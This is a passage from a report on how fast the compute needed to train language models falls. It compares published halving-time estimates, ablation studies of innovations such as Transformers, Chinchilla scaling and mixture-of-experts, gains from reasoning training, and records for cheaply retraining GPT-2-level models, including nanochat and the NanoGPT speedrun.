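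Whitfill also compared Ho's fitted value of β, about 0.04, with the value of about 0.37 from experiments that change the amount of data while keeping the method fixed. The rate of progress is β_year divided by β, so if only β is wrong, the rate is about nine times too high. Correcting it would lengthen the preprint's halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years.

That correction is probably too large. Whitfill calls it a first-pass argument, and the 2024 study attributes the difference to the scale of the models in its data. The two values of β also come from different formulas. The formula used in the experiments includes E, a loss that no amount of data can remove, while Ho's preferred formula sets E to zero. Setting E to zero makes the same losses appear to decline more slowly, which gives a smaller β.

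Ho nevertheless called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. The Rosetta Stone study partly avoids the problem by estimating the benefit of compute within single families of models, but it depends on just 12 of them. To fix the problem, Whitfill prefers experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random.

### Missing compute and changing scale

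Most of these studies count little compute beyond pre-training, although their benchmark scores include the benefits of post-training. A newer model that used as much compute for post-training as for pre-training would therefore look twice as efficient as it was. Scher believes that post-training added less than 10% to the compute of nearly all the models in the data, but names Grok 4 as an exception. Developers publish so little about post-training that outsiders cannot measure how quickly its efficiency improves.

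The standard formulas also assume that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes considers a hypothetical design whose advantage is ten times greater at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. If developers adopted it in 2018 and then only made their models larger, the formulas would show another tenfold improvement by 2025, even though nobody had invented anything after 2018. Byrnes thinks this effect explains most of the 8-month halving time.

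*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise calls the standard formula misspecified, because past innovations have mostly favoured large runs. If this is right, a rate that comes from growing scale doesn't apply to small builders whose budgets stay the same. Ho and colleagues had considered formulas in which the benefit of scale changes over time, but these predicted their data about as well as the simpler ones. Controlled experiments detect such effects better.

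### An estimate from inside a frontier company

Amodei's estimate of 4 times a year is based on experience at Anthropic. Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly finds improvements worth about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times and very occasionally 10 times. The older figure of 1.68 times a year that Amodei cites matches Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time, since 2^(12/16) is 1.68, so it comes from image classifiers. No published calculation supports Amodei's guess that the rate has since risen.

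Byrnes suspects double counting and also finds the total implausible. A fourfold improvement every year for seven years would compound to about 16,000-fold. Even if Amodei meant that progress was slower in the earlier years, Byrnes thinks the claim implies at least a 3,000-fold improvement since Transformers became dominant. Byrnes attributes a factor of less than 10 to the core learning algorithm, so better data, longer inputs and faster code would have to account for a factor of more than 300.

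Byrnes also warns against being reassured by the agreement between Amodei's estimate, Ho's estimate and the threefold yearly fall in the computing needed to answer a question. The threefold fall is about using models rather than training them, and the other two estimates may include different things.

### A best guess of ten times a year

Ho's essay for Epoch AI compares the published estimates. One is from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which models how training compute and algorithms together determine the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The table gives the central estimates in a common form.

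| Source | Evidence | Yearly fall in compute | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | ImageNet, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | ImageNet | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on text, 2012 to 2023 | 3 times | 7.5 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of tasks, 2019 to 2025 | 3 times | 7.6 months |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, 2022 to 2025, shared progress | 3.5 times | 6.7 months |
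| Amodei | Judgement from inside Anthropic | 4 times | 6 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Many benchmarks | 6 times | 4.7 months |
| Scher | Artificial Analysis index, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 57 times | 2 to 3 months |

Ho's best guess is that the total training compute needed to reach a fixed capability level, including post-training, falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% chance that the factor is between 2 and 50. Ho calls the evidence shoddy and says the guess might change from one day to the next.

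As evidence for a fast rate, Ho points out that different methods all show the compute requirement falling by a factor of several each year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. Comparing the two models suggests a similar rate, a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

The studies aren't independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Ho led two of them, and Scher also relied on Epoch AI's compute figures. Ho also doubts the faster rates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain in efficiency each year would imply a total gain of about a millionfold. The two models' designs don't look different enough to explain that. Ho suspects that better data and the growing scale of training account for much of the measured progress.

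For recent language models, the evidence supports a rate of at least 2 or 3 times a year better than any particular higher figure. Ho's guess is reasonable for a skilled developer that can draw on other companies' models and methods. The shared rate of about 3.5 times a year is a safer assumption for a developer of average skill.

Research since February 2026 has mostly reused the existing estimates. Epoch AI's list of its work, *AI software progress*, runs to September and contains no newer overall rate. In June, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) used 3 times a year as a cautious figure and cited the newer estimate of 6. In August, *The Closing Window* (2026), an AI governance paper, gave a range of 3 to 60. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still cited the preprint's 8.4 months and its interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which omits the uncertainty that the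 published version added.

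## Which innovations produced the savings

A halving time estimated from past models combines the effects of everything developers changed. To find out which changes mattered, researchers train models with and without an innovation and compare the compute needed to reach the same capability. In these experiments, two innovations account for most of the savings before 2023, and both save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

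### Gains that grow with the training run

The compute-equivalent gain of an innovation is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match the older method. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write this gain as a function f(C), where C is the compute the older method needs to reach a given loss. The newer method reaches the same loss with C/f(C). For example, if f(10²⁰) is 4, the newer method needs 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to match a 10²⁰ FLOP run of the older one.

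Scaling laws determine whether a single number can replace this function. Suppose that the loss, minus the part that no model can remove, is a/C^p for the older method and b/C^q for the newer one. Setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

If p and q are equal, the innovation saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, because C cancels out. If q is larger than p, the proportion saved grows with C, so a single number describes it at only one scale.

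### Removing one innovation at a time

Gundlach and colleagues began with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, about 1/50,000 the size of GPT-3. They swapped one component at a time for an older version, tried several learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 200, so all of these models predicted text badly.

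| Component | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function, a simple operation inside each layer | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 times |
| Position encoding, which marks the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 times |
| Schedule for lowering the learning rate | Older schedules | Cosine | Under 1.05 times |
| Normalisation, which keeps numbers in a workable range | After each block of layers | Before each block | 1.87 times |
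| Optimiser, the rule for updating parameters | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 to 1.87 times |

Each of these changes saves less than a factor of 2. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers introducing an innovation usually report a larger gain than later comparisons do.

Together, the changes save less compute than the product of their separate gains. Multiplying those gains, including the one from replacing the older LSTM design with a Transformer, predicts that the modern model needs 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9. For the four changes that separate a 2017-style Transformer from a modern one, the predicted gain is about 3.5 and the measured gain was 1.33. Comparing individual training curves instead of fitted lines gives 2.7 for those four changes, so the exact values are uncertain, but both are below the predicted gain.

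Gundlach and colleagues suggest that each generation's components suit one another, so an old component may work worse in a modern model than it did in its own time. Adding up the gains from separate papers therefore exaggerates total progress.

Three more efficiency gains come from other studies: about 2x from mixture-of-experts models, 3x from better datasets and 1.6x from better ways of splitting text into tokens. These bring the total gain for small models to about 76x. The historical record implies a gain of 22,000x, which is 290 times as large.

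### From LSTMs to Transformers

An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, processes text one token at a time and stores information from earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. A Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, can directly access every earlier token within its input limit.

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million on the same web text to see how the gap between the designs changes with scale. They fitted a power law to how each design improves with compute, and the exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the 2017-style Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The two Transformers improve at nearly the same rate, so the refinements since 2017 save about the same proportion of compute at every scale. The LSTM improves more slowly, so it falls further behind as compute grows.

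The next table applies the fitted formulas to the LSTM and the 2017-style Transformer. The published constants are rounded, so the results are approximate.

| LSTM's compute, C (FLOP) | Transformer's compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain, f(C) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 6 times |
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁷ | 30 times |
| 1.3 × 10²¹ | 10¹⁹ | 130 times |
| 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²² | 1,400 times |

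The Transformer's advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in its compute. Only the first row lies within the range of the experiments, because training the largest LSTM took about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND rule.

In their 2024 study of past models, Ho and colleagues estimated a much smaller gain from the Transformer of 7.2 times, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Their formula gave LSTMs and Transformers the same scaling exponents, so it couldn't represent an advantage that grows this quickly with compute. They warned that their estimate of a 22,000-fold total gain didn't account for how gains depend on scale, and that recent innovations might bring little or no benefit to much smaller models.

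### How to divide compute between size and data

The other large saving came from correcting a mistaken rule for dividing a compute budget between a model's parameters and its training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues published the rule in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues replaced it in 2022 with the one they used for Chinchilla. The table compares the two rules at the budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP that Gopher and Chinchilla shared, using the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues give for Kaplan's rule.

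| Rule | With ten times the compute | With Gopher's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 5.5 times the parameters, 1.8 times the tokens | 800 billion parameters, 120 billion tokens |
| Chinchilla | 3.2 times the parameters, 3.2 times the tokens | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens |

Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the mistake to the learning rate, which developers normally lower gradually until the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every model, so a run they judged partway through had a higher loss than a run whose schedule ended at that point. According to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Kaplan's models were also too small, and leaving out the parameters that represent individual tokens skewed the result. Other researchers have since confirmed that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, as *Chinchilla Scaling*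 (2024) reports, but the best number of tokens per parameter is lower when the data are better.

The saving from this correction also grows with scale. By Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula, Chinchilla's rule saves a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 11 at GPT-3's compute budget.

Few developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly, however. It would have given GPT-3 about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. By the same formula, OpenAI could have reached GPT-3's loss with about a third of the compute. This agrees with Ho and colleagues' estimate that the correction reduced the compute needed for the frontier models of their time by a factor of 2 to 4.

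### Rebuilding the historical total

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results to estimate how much less compute a leading model needed in 2023 than an LSTM with the same loss. They assumed a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, taken from Epoch AI's trend for notable models. GPT-4 used about 1,600 times as much compute. Because the factors multiply, the table gives each factor's share of the total on a log scale.

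| Innovation | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers trained by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other innovations | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent innovations account for 88%. Their factors multiply to 1,309, close to the 1,400 in the last row of the LSTM table. The Transformers in those experiments had plenty of training data, so Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much extra compute they would have needed under Kaplan's rule and credited that part of the savings to Chinchilla. An error in this step would change the shares of the two innovations but not the total.

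The reconstruction gives a total factor of 3,360 for 2023, which is 6.5 times smaller than the historical 22,000. Better data, untested innovations or errors in the exponents could explain the difference. Spread over 2012 to 2023, 3,360 is a factor of 2.1 a year, or a halving time of about 11 months. The first version of the paper put the total above 20,000, which seemed to explain the whole record, and several commentaries still quote that figure. The abstract of the newest version gives 6,930, which doesn't match the 3,360 in its detailed calculation.

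The weakest part of the calculation is the extrapolation. The final experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia chips. To estimate how much compute an LSTM would need to match the Transformer of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues had to extend the LSTM's line from about 10¹⁷ FLOP to about 10²⁵, eight powers of ten. They also recalculated the total with the difference between the exponents 25% larger or smaller. It ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they fixed the lines at their measured values at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they changed only the exponent and let the lines shift at small scales too.

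LSTMs may also be better than these experiments suggest. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and nobody has made a comparable effort with LSTMs. Better settings for larger LSTMs could narrow the gap.

In the Epoch AI essay on software progress, Anson Ho accepts that scale dependence matters but objects that the effect could change at untested scales. Ho also points out that models improved a good deal in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Scale dependence can't easily explain that, and improved data may explain it better. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that data has a far larger effect than most algorithmic changes.

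The experiments provide good evidence that Transformers gain more from compute than LSTMs do, but much weaker evidence for any particular estimate of the total savings. The fits are very close within the tested range, and experiments on speech models have also found steeper scaling for Transformers.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models replace the largest part of each Transformer layer with many smaller parts, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. The model can then store more without doing more calculation per token. Gundlach and colleagues treat this design as a twofold efficiency gain at every scale, but newer studies suggest that the gain is larger and grows with scale.

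Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models and found that the compute savings from mixture-of-experts models rise with the compute budget and with the share of experts that stay idle. Their formula predicted that a model using about 3% of its experts at a time would cut the compute needed by a factor of more than 7 at a budget of 10²² FLOP. To test this, they used the same trillion tokens to train a mixture-of-experts model that used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters per token and a "dense" model that used all of its 6.1 billion. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute.

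This is stronger evidence than the LSTM comparison because Tian and colleagues checked the prediction with a run close to the predicted size. But the dollar saving may be smaller than the FLOP saving, since the chips still have to hold all 17.5 billion parameters in memory.

*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) estimated even larger gains, of 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and more than 40-fold beyond 10²⁵ FLOP. This gain grows by only about 15% for each tenfold increase in compute, much more slowly than the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. The 40-fold figure is extrapolated from models of up to 3.7 billion parameters.

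Earlier researchers found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models shrinks as models grow. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to experiments that trained every model on the same amount of data, which left the larger ones undertrained. The question isn't settled, since the theory in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) implies that adding experts can mainly change the constants in a scaling law rather than its exponents.

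The twofold and sevenfold estimates can both be right because they apply to different designs. The twofold estimate is based on a fixed number of experts, as in older designs, while the sevenfold estimate comes from Tian and colleagues, who used many small experts and left most of them idle. Designs from 2024 and 2025 can't explain the gap in a reconstruction that stops in 2023, but they matter to anyone training a model now.

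Developers have adopted many other innovations since 2023. A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* listed more than a dozen from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, including the optimiser Muon, which the reader credited with a twofold gain. One of the researchers behind *On the Origin* replied that they had deliberately limited the study to the period from 2012 to the first half of 2023. The list shows that progress continued, but multiplying the gains from each innovation would repeat the mistake that the removal experiments revealed.

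### Progress that depends on the reference point

When an innovation's gains grow with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer who trains the same mixture-of-experts design with more compute every year. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their efficiency relative to dense Transformers doesn't grow at all, because they are exactly twice as efficient at every scale.

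The growth in the first comparison comes entirely from larger training budgets. The study's frontier training budget rises from 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in 2023 to 2 × 10²³ in 2025, nearly fourfold a year. With the fitted exponents, that increase multiplies a Transformer's lead over an LSTM by 1.6 to 1.7 a year, even if nobody changes the design.

Savings in the cost of reproducing a model should be measured against the method its developer used. GPT-4 is a transformer, so the growing advantage of transformers over LSTMs does not make it cheaper to match. A rate of cost decline measured from 2012 onwards partly reflects that kind of advantage.

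It's less clear how much this effect distorts the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. Another reader of the same post pointed out that their data include many Transformers of different sizes and dates. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the formula should show no progress among them. That is right in principle, but compute and release dates rose together in the data, so their effects are hard to separate.

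### What smaller builders gain

Developers with small budgets benefit less from scale-dependent innovations. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by only a factor of 20 between 2012 and 2023, a halving time of about 30 months, compared with 11 months at the frontier in the same reconstruction. They estimate that hardware improved by a factor of 32 over ten years, so tiny runs may have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms.

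*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, makes a similar comparison for a larger compute budget. It estimates a 155-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 for runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which means the compute needed halved about every 13 months. For runs that grew with the frontier, the halving time was about 7 months. Both figures come from the first version of *On the Origin*, but the newest constants give a gain of about 160 times at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP comes from the switch to Transformers, without which the halving time would be much longer.

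Builders who want to reproduce a past frontier model need much larger runs than these, but their target is also fixed. GPT-3 is a rough example. OpenAI already used a Transformer, so the largest factor in the reconstruction, 352, doesn't help to match it. A better balance of parameters and data saves a factor of about 3, a mixture-of-experts design 2 and modern components at most 1.33. If these gains multiply, the total is 8, which is a halving time of 12 months over the three years to mid-2023. Ho and colleagues' halving time of about 8 months would imply a saving of about 23 times over the same period. Replacing the mixture-of-experts factor of 2 with the sevenfold gain that Tian and colleagues found would raise the total to 28, but only in 2025, five years after GPT-3, so the halving time would still be about a year.

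Better data and post-training, which this calculation leaves out, may explain why some developers have caught up much faster. The 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2, for instance, includes gains from data and cheaper chips. But a halving time measured at the frontier overstates what a small builder saves from algorithms alone.

Small budgets also make it harder to find such innovations. An idea that saves 10% in a small experiment might give a tenfold saving in a large one, but a researcher who can afford only the small one could discard it. Forethought adds that these ideas become obvious as compute grows, since even a badly built Transformer would now easily beat an LSTM. Small builders may therefore depend on larger companies to discover and publish the methods that matter most.

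### Gains from reasoning training

These experiments all measure pre-training loss, so they miss one of the largest recent innovations, the reinforcement learning that turns a language model into a reasoning model. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the value of this training in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025).

The gain from reasoning training can be estimated from a curve relating the training compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their benchmark scores. The compute at which the curve reaches a reasoning model's score is divided by the compute of the model it was probably built on. On GPQA Diamond, o1 performed as well as its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, would have with about 9 times the pre-training compute. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about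 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute of these early models, so nearly all of the roughly tenfold gain was a net saving.

The saving in training comes with a higher cost of use. Even without its extended thinking mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and extended thinking multiplies that by another 10 to 20, so an answer can take 20 to 60 times as many tokens. Ho and Berg attribute about half of the gain, on a log scale, to the training and half to the extra thinking. In a tenfold gain, the training would therefore account for a factor of about 3. That estimate is probably too high, because the model writes longer answers than its predecessor even when extended thinking is off.

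A company serving millions of customers could soon spend more on extra tokens than it saved on training, while a small group that needs a few thousand answers would keep almost all of the savings.

The estimate is rough because it assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet differs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet only in its reasoning training, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed, and because the curves are based on few models. The gain also varies by task. With the largest thinking budget, it was four times as large on competition mathematics problems as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement, and models improved little at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken.

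Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* provides indirect evidence that reasoning models had a large effect. Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Other changes in the same period could have contributed.

The gain from reasoning training may also depend on scale. Reinforcement learning can reward correct answers only if the model sometimes finds them, and a very weak model rarely does. Forethought cites several studies in which small models stopped improving at a much lower level than larger ones. Nobody has yet measured how the gain changes with compute, so a builder with a small model can't count on the tenfold saving that Ho and Berg found near the frontier.

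## GPT-2 and later models rebuilt for less

Some developers measure the fall in training costs directly, by training a new model until it matches an old one and calculating what that cost. The old model is usually GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in early 2019. Its largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters, few enough that one person can now afford to train a model that matches it.

### The GPT-2 record

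Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has matched GPT-2 several times and published the code. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy puts the original training cost at about $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. His 2024 rebuild cost $672. By the end of January 2026, nanochat, his open project for training a small chatbot from scratch, could match GPT-2 in 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73.

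From $43,000 to $73 is a factor of about 590 in seven years. The cost fell 2.5-fold a year, halving about every 9 months.

Karpathy counts a model as matching GPT-2 when it beats GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, which combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The nanochat *Leaderboard* ranks entries by how long they take to train past that score on eight H100s. The next table also includes an earlier run from October 2025, which Willison described. All costs in the table assume a price of $24 an hour for the eight chips.

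| Date | Main change | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | First release | 12 | $288 |
| January 2026 | New baseline | 3.04 | $73 |
| February 2026 | 8-bit arithmetic | 2.91 | $70 |
| Early 2026 | Larger batches | 2.76 | $66 |
| March 2026 | A different dataset, ClimbMix | 2.02 | $48 |
| March 2026 | Changes found by an AI agent | 1.80 | $43 |
| 14 March 2026 | More changes found by an AI agent | 1.65 | $40 |

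AI agents found the improvements behind the last two records. Apidog's *train your own chatgpt* describes the 1.80-hour run as AI-discovered, and RepoPilot lists the 1.65-hour run under "autoresearch", Karpathy's name for a setup in which an agent edits the training code, tests the result and keeps the changes that help. Analytics Vidhya's *Karpathy's Autoresearch* reports that agents made 110 changes to nanochat in 12 hours.

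The record has probably fallen further since. In June, CLS (2026) announced in *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system* that an automated system at the company Recursive had beaten the best results on nanochat. The latest firm figure, $40, implies that the cost has halved every 8.4 months since 2019. GPU rental prices have since risen, reversing part of the decline. At November's median on-demand price of $3.92 per H100-hour, the $40 run would cost $52.

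Some of these records passed the threshold narrowly. The 2.02-hour run scored 0.2571, 0.0006 above GPT-2's score, and the instructions for nanochat entrants describe CORE as noisy. The 1.80-hour run scored 0.2690, so luck is less likely to explain that result.

### How much GPT-2 really cost

The 2019 price is the least reliable number in the record. Karpathy's post *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* takes the hardware and training time from a Reddit thread and a model card. Google's $8 rate was for a TPU v3 device, which contains four chips. If OpenAI used 32 devices, the $43,000 figure is correct at list prices. If it used 32 single chips, training cost about $10,750, and the halving time to January 2026 becomes 11.7 months.

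How much training GPT-2 received is also uncertain. Karpathy believes it was trained on 100 billion tokens, which would be about ten passes through its training text. By the 6ND rule, that would take 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Hans Gundlach, who led *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, considers a third as many or three times as many passes reasonable.

### Where the savings came from

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses that the 600-fold fall splits into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from code that makes better use of the chips and 8 from better data. Byrnes wanted to see whether such a fall was possible without enormous progress in algorithms, and didn't measure the factors separately.

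Gundlach instead worked through Karpathy's $672 rebuild of 2024, starting from a 2019 cost of $50,000. Hardware accounts for a factor of about 10. Karpathy also needed fewer than 30 billion tokens, which cut FLOP by another factor of 3. Dividing $50,000 by both factors leaves about $1,670, so better use of the chips has to account for the remaining factor of about 2.5.

The hardware factor of 10 looks too high. It is based on a 16-bit speed for the TPU but almost 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the H100, which is twice the H100's ordinary 16-bit peak. Using 16-bit speeds for both lowers the hardware factor to about 5.5 and raises the remainder to 4.5.

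The same method works for nanochat's $73 run, which used 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/21 of GPT-2's estimated compute. At $3 per H100-hour, the price of peak computing power had fallen 6.3-fold since 2019. The remaining factor of 4.5 comes from utilisation, which rose from about 11% of peak speed for GPT-2 to 50% for nanochat.

| Source of saving | Byrnes, to 2026 | From nanochat's FLOP count, to 2026 | Gundlach, to 2024 | Gundlach with 16-bit speeds |
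|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 6.3 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Better use of the chips | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Fewer FLOP | 40 | 21 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 600 | 590 | 75 | 75 |

The hardware factors agree well once the speeds are put on the same basis. The estimates differ mainly on how much of the saving came from using fewer FLOP and how much from using the chips better. The split depends on how many tokens OpenAI trained GPT-2 on, which isn't known. If it was 300 billion, nanochat used 62 times fewer FLOP and utilisation rose only 1.5-fold. If it was 33 billion, nanochat used only 7 times fewer FLOP and utilisation must have risen 13-fold.

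Byrnes and Gundlach also disagree about data. Byrnes attributes an eightfold saving to better text. Gundlach suspects that text quality alone accounts for a factor of 2 to 4, and that OpenAI wasted much of its compute by training on the same text too many times.

In all these versions, the FLOP needed fell more slowly than in the statistical estimates for language models. A 21-fold saving over seven years is a factor of about 1.5 a year, or 1.3 to 1.8 across the range of possible token counts. The threefold yearly fall that Ho and colleagues estimated would have produced a saving of about 2,200-fold over the same period. Even if everything except cheaper hardware counts as software progress, the GPT-2 record shows a factor of only 1.9 a year. GPT-2 is small by current standards, and the experiments with scale-dependent innovations also found slower progress for small runs.

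### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public competition called the NanoGPT speedrun holds more things constant. Entrants use eight H100s to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on a fixed collection of web text called FineWeb. The fastest run to reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb text set aside for testing wins. Each record comes with its code, so others can check what changed.

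In April, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the 77 records that 36 contributors had set since May 2024. The contributors had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up in 22 months. At $24 an hour, the cost of a run fell from $18 to $0.57, halving every 4.4 months.

Yet METR also reports that Gundlach and Parker Whitfill separately estimated that FLOP efficiency improves by only 1.6 to 1.7 times a year, which halves the compute needed about every 16 to 18 months. The difference comes mostly from the starting date. The first speedrun entry ran on 2024 hardware and software but still trained a GPT-2-style model, so Gundlach spreads the gains over the seven years since 2019. Counting from the start of the competition would give about 6.6 times a year.

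The longer period is the better choice for most of the gains, because in the first few months contestants were largely applying several years of other people's research. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to ideas that contestants imported from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to ideas they adapted and 1.6 to ideas they invented. Someone who starts with old code today can make the same early gains just as quickly, but only once.

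Almost all the speed-up came from doing fewer FLOP. Gundlach estimates that other improvements, such as faster code, contributed a factor of only about 1.1, because the first entry already used well-optimised software. Whitfill compared the speedrun with the original 2019 training methods and found a 707-fold speed-up on the same hardware. That figure includes the earlier gains from lower precision and FlashAttention.

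The competition keeps the dataset fixed, so these rates also leave out most of the progress in data. Gundlach estimates that better data and better use of it would contribute roughly another factor of 10 for the smallest GPT-2. That would raise the total gain since 2019 from about 30-fold to 300-fold, and the yearly rate to about 2.2-fold.

### Tricks that fit one race

Contestants optimise for one model size and one target loss, so some of their tricks may be useless elsewhere. Keller Jordan, who founded the competition, has said that some probably won't work in larger models. Others do, such as the optimiser Muon, which first appeared in the speedrun's third record and was later used to train the large Chinese models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

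Tests on larger models are fairly encouraging. The savings look similar at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly bigger for the smaller model. But even the larger model is less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. The yearly rate of 1.6 implies a 6.8-fold gain between 2019 and 2023, whereas Gundlach's experiments with separate innovations predicted only a 2.85-fold gain. Gundlach suspects that overfitting to the competition explains part of the gap, and that the experiments missed some useful innovations.

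The latest record shows the problem much more clearly. In October, Brunborg cut the training time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 (*N-gram hinted language modeling*, 2026). The computer's ordinary processors had been mostly idle while the GPUs trained the model, and Brunborg used them to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text, listing which tokens most often follow a given sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

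The hints work best on text that occurs more than once. Brunborg's test text includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and the Book of Revelation, which each appear one to five times in the table's source. Hints reduce a model's loss on such passages from between 3.4 and 4.6 to between 0.03 and 0.19. Most of the overall gain, however, comes from more ordinary text, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

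This saves money for anyone who wants to predict web text, and at $24 an hour the run costs less than 5 cents. It is weaker evidence that GPT-2's abilities have become six times cheaper, because a model that looks up the end of a quotation reaches the target loss without necessarily getting better at the reasoning tests in CORE. This one record also raises the average yearly gain since early 2019, measured by training time, from a factor of about 1.7 to 2.2.

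AI agents have had less success in the speedrun than in nanochat. Only four of the 77 records in METR's review are credited to an agent, each jointly with a person, and METR judged none of their ideas to be deep. One agent did find that the program had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

The company Prime Intellect tested newer agents on a version of the race in which they could change only the optimiser. Its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs with 18 models. The best model, Claude Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the human record. The company found that the agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods but needed new human records to keep improving.

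### From GPT-2 towards GPT-3

In *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, Vergnes (2026), a hobbyist, describes training a model above GPT-2's level for $998. The model has 3.8 billion parameters and scored 0.384 on CORE, compared with 0.310 for an earlier nanochat model that cost about the same. Vergnes trained it on 65 billion tokens in 43 hours, using eight rented Nvidia B200s. By the 6ND rule, this took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than twice the estimate for GPT-2 and about 1/200 of GPT-3's compute.

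Vergnes paid about $2.90 per chip-hour. At $9.32, November's median on-demand price for the closely related B300, the same number of chip-hours would cost about $3,200. It's also unclear how close the model comes to GPT-3, because OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights and outsiders can't run CORE on it.

Meta's earlier attempt to rebuild GPT-3 suggests that keeping the old design saves little money. Its 2022 model, OPT-175B, has the same number of parameters as GPT-3, and Meta's training log implies a cost almost equal to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-3.

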